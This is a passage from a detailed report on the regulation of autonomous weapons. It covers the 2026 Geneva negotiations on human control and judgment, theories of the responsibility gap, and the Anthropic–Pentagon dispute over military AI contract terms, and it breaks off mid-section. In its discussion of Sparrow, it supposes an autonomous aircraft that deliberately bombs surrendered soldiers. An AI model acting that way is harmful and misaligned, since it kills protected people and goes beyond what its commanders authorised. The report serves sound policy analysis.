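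Sweden and Belgium reminded the group that "human judgment and control" was already a concession, since they and many others had started from "meaningful human control". Campaigners also noticed that the wording was getting weaker, and one side event during the session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

### What the word order changed

Delegates debated the swapped phrase on 1 September. According to the United Nations transcript, which was generated by speech-recognition software, the chair explained that some delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". The chair also proposed a second sentence, under which human beings exercise this control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the anticipated effects of the attack that using the weapon will comply with IHL. The two changes were offered together, and the second sentence was meant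 to reassure the states that disliked the first change.

Israel welcomed the new order. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, its delegate argued that "human judgment and control" reads like a single concept and suggests that people must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Israel wanted to be able to rely on judgment that people exercise earlier, when they design the weapon, set its parameters, plan the mission and activate it. The United States added that the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that weapons have had automated controls for decades.

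The United Kingdom had a more theoretical reason to accept "control" without an adjective. In its view, people make the legal judgments, and control consists of the measures that put those judgments into effect. For example, if a commander judges that a strike will endanger fewer civilians after midnight, a timer that keeps the weapon inactive until then is a measure of control, even though no person is controlling the weapon at 11 p.m. The British delegate called human mechanisms only one part of the controls that the law may require.

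Norway and Pakistan wanted "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control". Pakistan's delegate pointed out that only people could set the area, the duration and the types of target. If the text says "human judgment" but only "control", readers may conclude that a machine could control itself. Portugal feared that the new phrase would permit control without a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch (2026) also recommended applying "human" to both words.

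Other states cared more about the order of the two terms. Egypt argued that judgment has to come first because it determines the purpose of control, and that if control came first, a weapon might meet the requirement through its technical mechanisms alone. Sri Lanka connected the order to criminal liability, which depends on what a person knew and intended. China, by contrast, saw judgment as embedded in human control, but it also supported returning to the original wording.

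The change in word order probably matters little by itself. The more important change is that "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", since "control and human judgment" can easily mean control by anything plus judgment by people. But the chair's second sentence specified that human beings exercise control, and Greece accepted the new wording for that reason. Norway was also prepared to accept it as part of a package. The debate then moved to whether the second sentence required enough of those human beings.

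### Deciding once, before launch

Norway objected that the second sentence seemed to treat one determination before activation as enough. The delegate said that it sometimes is, but that the law of war also requires constant care to spare civilians, so people must reassess an attack when circumstances change. New Zealand, Switzerland and Austria had similar concerns. An officer might correctly determine at dawn that a drone's patrol will be lawful, but refugees could be on the road below it by noon.

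Israel and the United States, by contrast, objected that the same sentence demanded too much. They read it as requiring a specific legal determination for each use of a weapon, which in their view the law doesn't require. The United States added that such a determination isn't always possible in practice.

Ireland proposed a replacement stating that constant direct human control isn't necessary. But people would have to retain the judgment needed to determine that the weapon's effects will be lawful in the circumstances, and the ability to act on that judgment throughout the weapon's operation. The Irish delegate explained that the longer a weapon operates by itself, the less meaningful a decision made before activation becomes.

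Pakistan supported Ireland and explained why the issue mattered by distinguishing care from capacity. Care is a standard of conduct that a commander meets by acting diligently, while capacity is an ability to act that depends on what the weapon allows people to do. A diligent commander would therefore comply with a rule that requires only care, whatever the system could do. The planners of the hypothetical missile strike on a ministry would satisfy a rule requiring care but break one requiring capacity, because nobody could stop the missile after launch.

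Singapore replied that in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, a person can't intervene meaningfully while the system is operating, so a capacity "throughout" its operation seemed both impossible and contrary to the idea of autonomy. Germany worried that "throughout" implied constant oversight and suggested deleting it. Finland noted that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack.

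Norway answered that Singapore had misread the proposal. If the law requires a judgment at a certain moment, people must be able to apply that judgment to the system then, but the law doesn't require a fresh judgment for every interception. On this reading, the crew of a ship must be able to switch off its defences when an airliner approaches, but needn't be able to veto each shot at a missile. That meets most of Singapore's objection. However, Ireland's wording doesn't make this limit obvious, and a government buying weapons under the rule might reasonably want it stated explicitly.

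Finland also observed that an autonomous weapon's own software might still abort an attack after a person no longer could. This could save lives, and a good commander would want the feature. But no human exercises that control at the time, so a state could cite the feature to argue that humans do not need to be able to intervene.

### The number of engagements

The chair's September proposal also removed the limit on how many engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. The chair said the group had no consensus on whether it needed this limit, because the text already mentioned limiting the scale of an operation.

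Norway wanted to restore the limit on how many attacks a weapon can make before a person must authorise more. Norway argued that the limit makes the weapon more likely to behave as the commander intended. Ireland, Portugal, Egypt, Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted the limit in the text. Egypt called it one of the few safeguards in the text that anyone could count and verify.

In an invented example, 40 drones that can each strike once search farmland for troop carriers, and their software mistakes a common model of tractor for one. If the drones may make only five attacks before a person renews their authorisation, an officer who looks at those five strikes has a chance to notice the mistake. Without the limit, the drones could destroy 40 tractors before anyone looks.

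Czechia gave the counterexample of a defence against many incoming threats. If 30 missiles approach a ship and its gun may make only five engagements at a time, the crew must renew the authorisation five times, perhaps in less than a minute. Türkiye said that a fixed number makes little sense when many platforms attack together. Italy doubted that the limit would control anything and thought it could lead to a proliferation of systems, presumably because an army could get around a per-weapon limit by buying more weapons.

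Czechia's objection applies only to a low limit. The provision never set a number, so a navy could have allowed its gun 500 engagements and its drones five. Türkiye's and Italy's objections are harder to answer, because someone would have to decide whether the limit applies to each drone, the swarm or the whole operation. If it applied to each of the 40 drones, a limit of one would still permit all 40 attacks on tractors.

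### The American proposals

The United States opposed any legal standard of control and judgment but proposed its own list of measures, which was stricter than the chair's in some places and looser in others. The American delegate said the rules on attacks always require using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its anticipated effects, and limiting harm to civilians.

The American text on assessment was more concrete than the chair's, since it expressly covered expected civilian deaths and injuries and damage to civilian objects. On limits, the delegate argued that the chair's word "can" was too weak, because people must actually limit a weapon's effects where the law requires it, not just be able to. The ICRC had read the same word as deliberately flexible, because users would need to be able to limit the effects but would not have to do so every time.

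The United States was less demanding about stopping a weapon. It wanted states to take measures "to the extent feasible" to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, and to neutralise a weapon that no longer serves its military purpose. It took the neutralisation measure from the Convention's existing rules on mines. It also argued that the law sets no abstract time limits on how long a weapon may operate.

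"Feasible" is an ordinary term in the law of war, but the proposal didn't specify whether feasibility is judged at the time of the attack or when the army buys its weapons. If an army buys drones without a radio link to save money, recalling them is not feasible on the day of the attack, though it would have been if the army had bought different drones.

### Which measures survived

Many of the later changes were in the details. The table follows each measure from December to the last days of the session.

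| Measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command, with human legal assessment | The chair kept both parts on 3 September but separated them |
| Limits on targets, duration and area | These were still in the chair's proposal on 1 September |
| Limit on the number of engagements | The chair removed it on 1 September |
| No change of mission parameters without a human | This was still in the text on 4 September, hours before adoption |
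| Deactivation | It was still in the proposal on 1 September, and the chair announced no major change on 3 September |
| Defined perimeter and military targets only | This was gone before the final session |

The ICRC, which wants strict limits on the types of target, regretted the loss of an earlier restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

The measure on mission parameters drew the most technical questions. India asked how large a change has to be to count as "substantial". New Zealand suggested "materially", to catch small changes with real consequences, and the chair used "material" in the revised draft of 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript. Belgium noted that the wording let any human approve a change, even an employee of the manufacturer, and wanted the approver to be someone operating the system. Türkiye worried about jamming, because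 a drone that has lost its radio link may need to adjust its plan to finish the mission or protect itself.

The revised draft also omitted a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully. The chair explained that some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that already exist. Switzerland said the draft was already the minimum it needed to move forward.

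Delegates were still negotiating on the evening of 4 September. The chair presented the adopted report the following week and said it contained a requirement of control and human judgment, an explanation of how people exercise them, and measures for doing so. Austria complained in the same transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

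### Türkiye's understanding

Hours before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard beyond existing IHL and don't require constant direct human control at every phase. It understood "must" in the text to restate obligations that each state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it has fewer of these treaty obligations than most of the other states.

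Türkiye also stated that the rule on mission parameters allows a weapon to act autonomously, including to navigate and protect itself, within parameters a human authorised earlier. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

Like Türkiye, the United States, Australia, Czechia and Israel regard control and judgment as ways of complying with the law, with no separate legal force. Ireland replied during the session that the group was meant to explain how existing rules apply when technology changes, and that merely restating them would add nothing. The chair's word "requirement" therefore obscures a disagreement. A state can accept that it needs control and human judgment to comply with IHL and still maintain that it breaks no rule if it complies without them.

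### Flexibility and nominal compliance

Two phrases from the September debate would make it easy to comply in name only. The chair's proposal included "directly or indirectly", and Israel wanted to introduce the list of measures with "can include, where appropriate" instead of the chair's "include, inter alia".

Suppose a manufacturer programs a drone to recognise armoured vehicles. In spring, an army lawyer determines that using it against such vehicles in a certain province will be lawful. In autumn, a brigade releases the drone there for two weeks without a radio link. The army can say that people controlled the drone indirectly through its programming, that a person made the legal determination, and that it had a chain of command. It can also say that a shorter mission, a smaller area and a means of deactivation were not appropriate this time. But if thousands of refugees moved into the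 province in summer, no one's judgment took them into account.

Several states anticipated this problem. Bangladesh warned that indirect control could become merely remote or procedural, and that permissive wording could make safeguards optional. Nigeria wanted the text to rule out nominal human involvement. Sri Lanka called "indirect" a legal loophole because the word could allow control to consist only of programming before the mission.

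Existing law would still apply to the brigade. The draft's ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit might also cover the drone, and the ICRC (2026) singled out that ban as important to keep. But the army would normally be the first to decide whether it had anticipated the effects well enough. If the list were optional, the army also wouldn't have to explain why it had left out the other measures.

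The states that wanted flexibility also had good reasons. People can control a weapon indirectly, and a missile that homes in only on a certain type of radar, in an area without civilians, may be under better control than a drone with a distracted operator. France pointed out that not every measure is necessary in every context, and the United States noted that states have different legal obligations and implement them differently. China preferred to require deactivation features only "as needed", because some small weapons already shut down by themselves when they lose their connection.

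Russia went further at the September preparatory meeting. It called human control an important element in complying with IHL but said each state should decide the specific forms and methods. That would make the commitment almost impossible to break, since a state could adopt whatever form of control its weapons already had.

The ICRC replied that the measures were already flexible. They set no maximum area or number of hours, so a state could adapt all of them to a ship's gun or to a drone. This seems right for most of the measures, since requiring every state to set some limit on area and duration would not have prevented any of the defensive uses that delegates described. The reply is less convincing for deactivation, because some munitions can't be stopped once fired, though the December draft's "and/or" had allowed for self-destruction instead.

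### The Review Conference of November 2026

The adopted report recommended that the Convention's Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide how the group should continue. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing and that the elements should become the basis for negotiating a protocol, which would bind the states that joined it.

Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed much the same. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that his proposal of 23 October called for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Seven countries had asked for a faster schedule, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027.

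Six days later, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee in favor of moving to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. The vote couldn't force a decision in Geneva, where the consensus rule allowed either the United States or Russia to block a protocol. Løvold reports that both countries preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

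The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November with a compromise in which states agreed to develop new rules within two years but left open whether the rules would be legally binding, according to a Reuters report, *'Killer robots'* (2026), carried by The News International. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and diplomats had spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words.

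The outcome kept Peru's deadline but not its protocol. The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will itself recommend whether the document should have legal force, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The same states will therefore have to reach consensus on a question they have just failed to settle.

Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the Convention, where no single government would have a veto. About 100 countries supported binding rules in November, so such talks might well produce a treaty with stricter wording on human control. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel probably wouldn't join.

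## Human responsibility

Delegates in Geneva agreed on responsibility more easily than on control. According to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025), states increasingly shared the view that human accountability cannot be delegated to machines. They agreed on less than it seems, because "responsible" has at least four meanings and a government can accept the principle with only one of them in mind.

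### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose an army drone destroys an ambulance that its software has mistaken for a troop carrier. The captain who launched it was responsible for checking the area, meaning that this was her duty, and she did it properly. A scratched lens was responsible for the mistake, meaning that it was the cause. A technician who noticed the scratch but, to get home early, passed the drone as fit to fly is responsible in the sense of deserving blame. The government is responsible in the sense of being legally liable to the victims' families, even though no minister knew of the drone.

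Each kind of responsibility here falls on a different person or thing, including a piece of glass. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), using a story about a drunken sea captain. A rule that a human must answer for the outcome mainly concerns blame and liability, but duty also matters because failing in a duty is a common ground for both.

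The Pentagon's AI ethical principles mostly concern duty. They require personnel to use judgment and care "while remaining responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI ...". "Remaining" implies that the duty continues when software takes over a task. But the principles don't specify who is punished or pays compensation if something goes wrong, and "personnel" could be anyone in the department. OpenAI's phrase "human responsibility for the use of force" can be read in the same ways.

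Under the December draft by the GGE on LAWS, states and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions" about autonomous weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Responsibility here most likely means legal liability, since the draft refers to "applicable international law". A drone can cause a death, but it cannot be legally liable for one, because international law places no obligations on it and it has no money or freedom to lose. The words "for their decisions" leave some room for evasion, since a commander could accept responsibility for launching a drone but deny responsibility for the ambulance it hit. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate wanted the text to cover the consequences of the decisions as well.

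### Commanders and states in existing law

A commander can be guilty of war crimes that other people commit. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, this applies if the commander had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

The doctrine of command responsibility is poorly suited to autonomous weapons because it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. A drone can't commit a war crime, since that requires a guilty state of mind. A prosecutor could still use the doctrine against a general whose captains launched drones unlawfully. The prosecutor could also charge a captain directly for the attack, but would then have to prove what the captain knew or intended.

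A state can be responsible for a wrongful act even if no individual officer is guilty. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) recognised that a state bears international responsibility for its wrongful acts, including those that involve autonomous weapons. Türkiye resisted much of the later text on accountability but accepted this basic rule. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that a state answers for its own organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

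A state is legally responsible only if the act was wrongful. If an army took all feasible precautions and reasonably believed that a truck was military, destroying it may have been lawful, and the state may owe the driver's family nothing. States can also pay without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 by agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down their airliner.

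### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this becomes unfair when a machine learns from experience after leaving the factory, because its behaviour may then depend on rules that nobody wrote or can predict. His argument also covered civilian machines, such as an elevator that learns how to serve its passengers.

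Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). The argument comes down to three premises:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a death only if they could foresee and influence what led to it.
3. If a weapon is autonomous enough to make its own choices, nobody can foresee and influence those choices sufficiently.

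It follows that using such a weapon is wrong, however accurate it is.

Sparrow argues that the least an army owes its enemies is that someone accept responsibility for killing them. Killing people without this treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. Courts also couldn't prosecute war crimes if they couldn't identify anyone to try. Sparrow allows for accidents in which nobody is at fault, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

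To show that nobody would be responsible, Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers after they have laid down their arms. It does so deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be committing a war crime, but Sparrow finds nobody to try when the aircraft does it.

One objection to military robots is that if an autonomous aircraft attacks the wrong people, nobody can appropriately be punished for it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. The programmers may have warned the army of this risk. Even if they didn't, the aircraft has learned from experience since they built it, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander sent the aircraft into battle, but its orders influenced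 its choice of target without determining it. The aircraft itself can't be punished unless it can suffer in a way that would move people to pity it.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to take the blame. An army could declare the commanding officer responsible, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair to the officer.

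The argument doesn't cover every weapon now called autonomous. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007 were morally like long-range artillery, whose users answer for shells that land in the wrong place. Having a human approve each attack would also solve the problem for a while, but Sparrow expected pressure for speed to lead militaries to remove that person eventually. A version of the same problem arises when a pilot must rely on a computer to tell friend from foe. If the computer is wrong, it isn't obvious that the pilot who fired is to blame. The same doubt applies to an officer who approves targets from a software-generated list.

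### Replies to Sparrow

Many critics reject the premise that nobody can foresee and influence what the weapon does. A commander who knows a drone's error rate can predict roughly how many wrong strikes it will make, though not which ones, and is responsible for accepting that risk. At a rate of one in 200, ordering 1,000 attacks means accepting about five wrong strikes. If nobody has tested the drone well enough to estimate its error rate, launching it is itself reckless, and the commander can be held responsible for that.

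Sparrow would reply that this treats the drone as an inaccurate gun, when it is supposed to choose its own targets. But Schieman argues that a weapon that can't deserve praise or blame is morally a tool, however sophisticated, so the ordinary ethics of war is enough to determine who is to blame for a wrongful killing. This seems right for a drone that classifies vehicles. It is less clear for the aircraft in Sparrow's story, which weighs reasons and decides to kill prisoners, although someone still chose to arm it.

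The nature of the weapon matters more in Sparrow's later work. In *Robots and respect*, the argument that using robots to kill fails to respect the enemy is strongest if the robot itself is seen as the killer. If people kill by means of the robot, convention largely determines what respect requires. Sparrow still considers this weaker version of the argument enough to justify a ban.

The premise about fairness can also be challenged, because blame doesn't require foreseeing the exact harm. A driver who races past a school and hits a child is to blame, even without foreseeing which child it would be. Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough for moral blame.

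Recklessness is not always enough to convict someone of a war crime. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Galić* case that it could suffice for the crime of attacking civilians. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court is generally stricter and requires intent and knowledge, such as knowing that a death will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who accepted a 5% chance of hitting a clinic might therefore deserve blame but still be acquitted by that court.

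The responsibility gap that worries Sparrow's readers also exists without autonomous weapons. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. People chose the target and fired the guns. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges because it concluded that the strike was unintentional and therefore not a war crime. Much of the gap comes from how the law defines war crimes.

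Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, try to make it fair to hold someone responsible for robots they don't control. They agree with Sparrow that somebody must answer for everything done in a war, but propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, as if writing a "blank check". Holding a general responsible would be fair if the general had volunteered on these terms.

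This works better for liability than for blame. If I agree to pay for any damage my neighbour's dog does, I owe the money when it bites someone, but I haven't wronged the person it bit. The general might likewise resign or go to prison under the agreement without having done anything wrong. Still, the general would have a strong reason to ask about the robots' error rate before signing.

States can also partly meet the demand that someone answer for each death. A government can investigate, explain to the relatives what happened, apologise and pay compensation, which is much of what Sparrow says the army owes them. But a government can't go to prison, and taxpayers bear the cost while the officials who took the risk may lose nothing.

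Even with all these replies, nobody is to blame for some deaths. In the example of the 1,000 attacks, suppose human pilots would have hit 20 wrong targets instead of the drone's five. A commander who tested the drone, limited the area and chose it for its accuracy has behaved well, and perhaps so has everyone else involved. Sparrow's demand for a responsible person would then be a reason to use pilots instead, which would mean 15 more wrong strikes. Most people would probably not accept those strikes just to have someone to blame, but they might reasonably insist that the state compensate the victims of the drone's five.

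### Whether responsibility needs control

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, told the Geneva group that "meaningful responsibility and accountability" are possible only with meaningful human control. This is largely true of blame, because it would be unfair to blame a soldier for a strike they could not anticipate, limit or stop.

A person can be to blame for a harm without having had control when it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time of the crash, but could have decided not to drink or not to drive. In the same way, an officer who releases a drone without a radio link over a town has knowingly given up the ability to stop it. The officer can be to blame for whatever follows, and more so because nobody could recall the drone.

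The claim fails for strict liability, under which a person or state must pay for harm without having been at fault. In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, went out of control and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. A 1972 treaty makes a state that launches a space object absolutely liable for damage on the ground. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981. Nobody needed to show that a Soviet engineer could have steered the satellite away. States could write a similar rule for autonomous weapons, including those their users control least.

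Campaigners could answer that payment without fault isn't "meaningful" responsibility. If they mean that it doesn't identify a wrongdoer, they are right, but then their claim is about blame. Payment wouldn't satisfy relatives who want to know who made the decision.

According to the United Nations transcript, Panama's delegate said that human control is necessary to determine who would be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon violated international humanitarian law. Human control helps with this partly by providing evidence. If an officer must set the area, duration and types of target before each mission, investigators have someone to question and a decision to examine. But good records could identify an officer who had very little control, so knowing who approved the mission doesn't establish that they could have prevented the strike.

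### The accountability provisions in Geneva

The December draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems adds specific measures to the general principle of human responsibility. Under the draft, states "must" ensure individual accountability for the use of autonomous weapons and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may violate international humanitarian law. They "should" also give personnel understandable interfaces, guidance and training.

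In September, Türkiye objected to the word "must" in the rule on individuals. It accepted that individuals are criminally responsible for international crimes but, according to the United Nations transcript, considered it unsettled how this applies when a system identifies, selects and attacks a target by itself. The delegate asked for "should ensure", or at most "must uphold". This is close to Sparrow's worry that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible, but Sparrow would forbid the weapon for that reason, whereas Türkiye wanted a weaker commitment to holding individuals responsible.

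The chair answered that this difficulty was the reason for including terms such as traceability and predictability. As Pakistan had explained most clearly, investigators can't establish who should answer for what a system did if they can't trace and explain it. The British delegate noted in a later United Nations transcript that "traceable" usually has a narrower technical meaning. It refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind an AI system's output rather than tracing a weapon back to a decision-maker. Both are useful to an investigator. In the ambulance case, reconstructing the output could reveal that the lens was scratched, and tracing the weapon could reveal that the technician had approved the drone.

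Russia considered these terms unclear and wanted to delete the paragraph on investigations as interference in states' internal affairs. The United States called such investigations good practice and wanted "should" instead of "must". Pakistan pointed out that the paragraph left each state free to design its own mechanism. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine said the duty to investigate reflects customary law and isn't purely an internal matter.

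The United States also tried to separate "responsibility" from "accountability", which the draft used together. Its version would have kept states and individuals "responsible" for their decisions, on the grounds that "accountability" cannot be transferred to machines. The delegate said this matched the correct understanding of the terms but defined neither. The distinction is probably between being bound by the law and having to answer to someone for breaking it.

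The adopted report contains measures on responsibility and accountability, its chair told the preparatory committee for the November conference, according to the United Nations transcript. But it no longer includes predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It also no longer refers to design and development, which makes it easier to overlook the people who build the weapons. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. Without these, an outside investigator may learn who launched a drone but not why it attacked an ambulance.

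### The moral crumple zone

If investigators can't work out what went wrong inside a system, they may blame the person closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had only limited control.

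A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 partly fits this pattern. An Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and relied on the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene, but she was looking down. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

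Vasquez was the only person criminally punished for the crash, although she deserved only some of the blame. Federal investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of operators. The company's engineers had also made several decisions that Vasquez couldn't change.

The same thing can easily happen under a rule that requires human responsibility. In the invented targeting cell, again, three reviewers share 3,600 nominations a day and have 30 seconds for each. Their commander could order that each reviewer be personally responsible for every strike they approve. One nomination in ten is wrong, so a reviewer who approves everything would be responsible for 120 wrong strikes a day. The order wouldn't give reviewers more time to check targets, and it would probably protect the commander.

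Human responsibility is the easiest of these requirements to meet on paper, because it takes only a name on a form. An army that claims to have a human in the loop must at least build an approval step into the system, and one that claims control needs some way to limit or stop the weapon. But an army can name a responsible officer for any weapon, including one that nobody watches or can recall, even if that officer is absent when the weapon is used.

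In Geneva, the United States proposed moving the provision on automation bias into the paragraph that promotes human responsibility. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate argued that the bias is "fundamentally a challenge for personnel". The proposal has some merit, because that paragraph asks states to provide better interfaces and training. But an army could also treat automation bias as the reviewer's personal failing, and punish a trained lieutenant for trusting a machine even when the schedule left no time to check its output.

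### Why require responsibility at all

The best argument for requiring human responsibility is that the requirement can be met at any level of automation. A ship's crew may have only seconds to approve an interception, and operators cannot stop a drone that has lost its radio link. But people still decided to buy the weapon, tested it, and ordered its use. A law can hold these people or their state responsible for the result without requiring any of them to be present when the weapon fires.

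Making governments pay compensation for unlawful strikes can also give them a reason to be careful beforehand. Suppose a better camera for a fleet of drones costs $20 million and would prevent 40 unlawful strikes, each of which would cost the government $1 million in compensation. A government that expects to pay would save $20 million overall by buying the camera, but if it expects to pay nothing, the camera is only a $20 million expense. Lawmakers don't need to know anything about cameras for this to work, whereas a rule listing approved safety features would soon be out of date.

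The incentive depends on someone enforcing the liability. Foreign victims of a military strike can rarely sue the state that attacked them, because its own courts usually refuse such cases and other countries' courts grant it immunity. When the United States pays the families of civilians killed in combat, it generally does so at its own discretion, as a condolence. A rich government might also regard compensation as an ordinary cost of war and change nothing.

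Liability also has to fall on the people who can reduce the risk. The threat of it may make the captain who launches the drones choose her targets more carefully, but she can't order a new camera. The officials who can order one will have little reason to do so if the captain takes the blame for every ambulance the drones hit.

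## What AI companies' military contracts require

The companies that build AI models can also reduce the risk of a wrong strike, because they know how the models fail and choose the terms of sale. In 2026 those terms led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. OpenAI, Google and others signed their own contracts, and the public parts of these describe the human role in quite different words.

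### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

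In autumn 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon by email that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The restriction still allowed decision support. US Central Command reportedly used Anthropic's models to help identify targets in Iran, even after Hegseth had banned the company (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The company's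 two restrictions don't specify how carefully an officer must check such a target.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The district court later pointed out that the threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

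Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation, and OpenAI signed its agreement the same day.

The Pentagon also accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later explained the accusation. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a restriction. That would have put a company executive in the loop, because the Pentagon couldn't have gone ahead if nobody answered. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage restrictions. But if Michael's account is right, the Pentagon had good reason to dislike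 the idea.

### Who should decide what the military may do

The government argues that Congress and the president should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, because they answer to voters and Anthropic's executives do not. Trump wrote that the decision belonged to the commander-in-chief, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

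Thayer (2026) also makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, that a vendor of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Some critics of military AI share part of the concern. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, who worries that private corporations now make determinations in war that are "ultimately state obligations".

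Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. He justified the restrictions by citing a manufacturer's knowledge of its product's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

The reliability argument and the government's argument are easier to reconcile than the public statements suggest. A helicopter manufacturer can refuse to clear its aircraft for flying in ice without claiming authority over the air force, and the air force can buy a different helicopter. The district court noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI vendor, and objected instead to the punishment.

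The argument that elected officials should decide is also weaker than it sounds for weapons, because the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that appointed officials wrote and can waive. Anthropic's argument about reliability would no longer hold if a model passed demanding enough tests. Anthropic would then have to rely on its values, and an elected government arguably has a better claim than a company to settle a disagreement about values.

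### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

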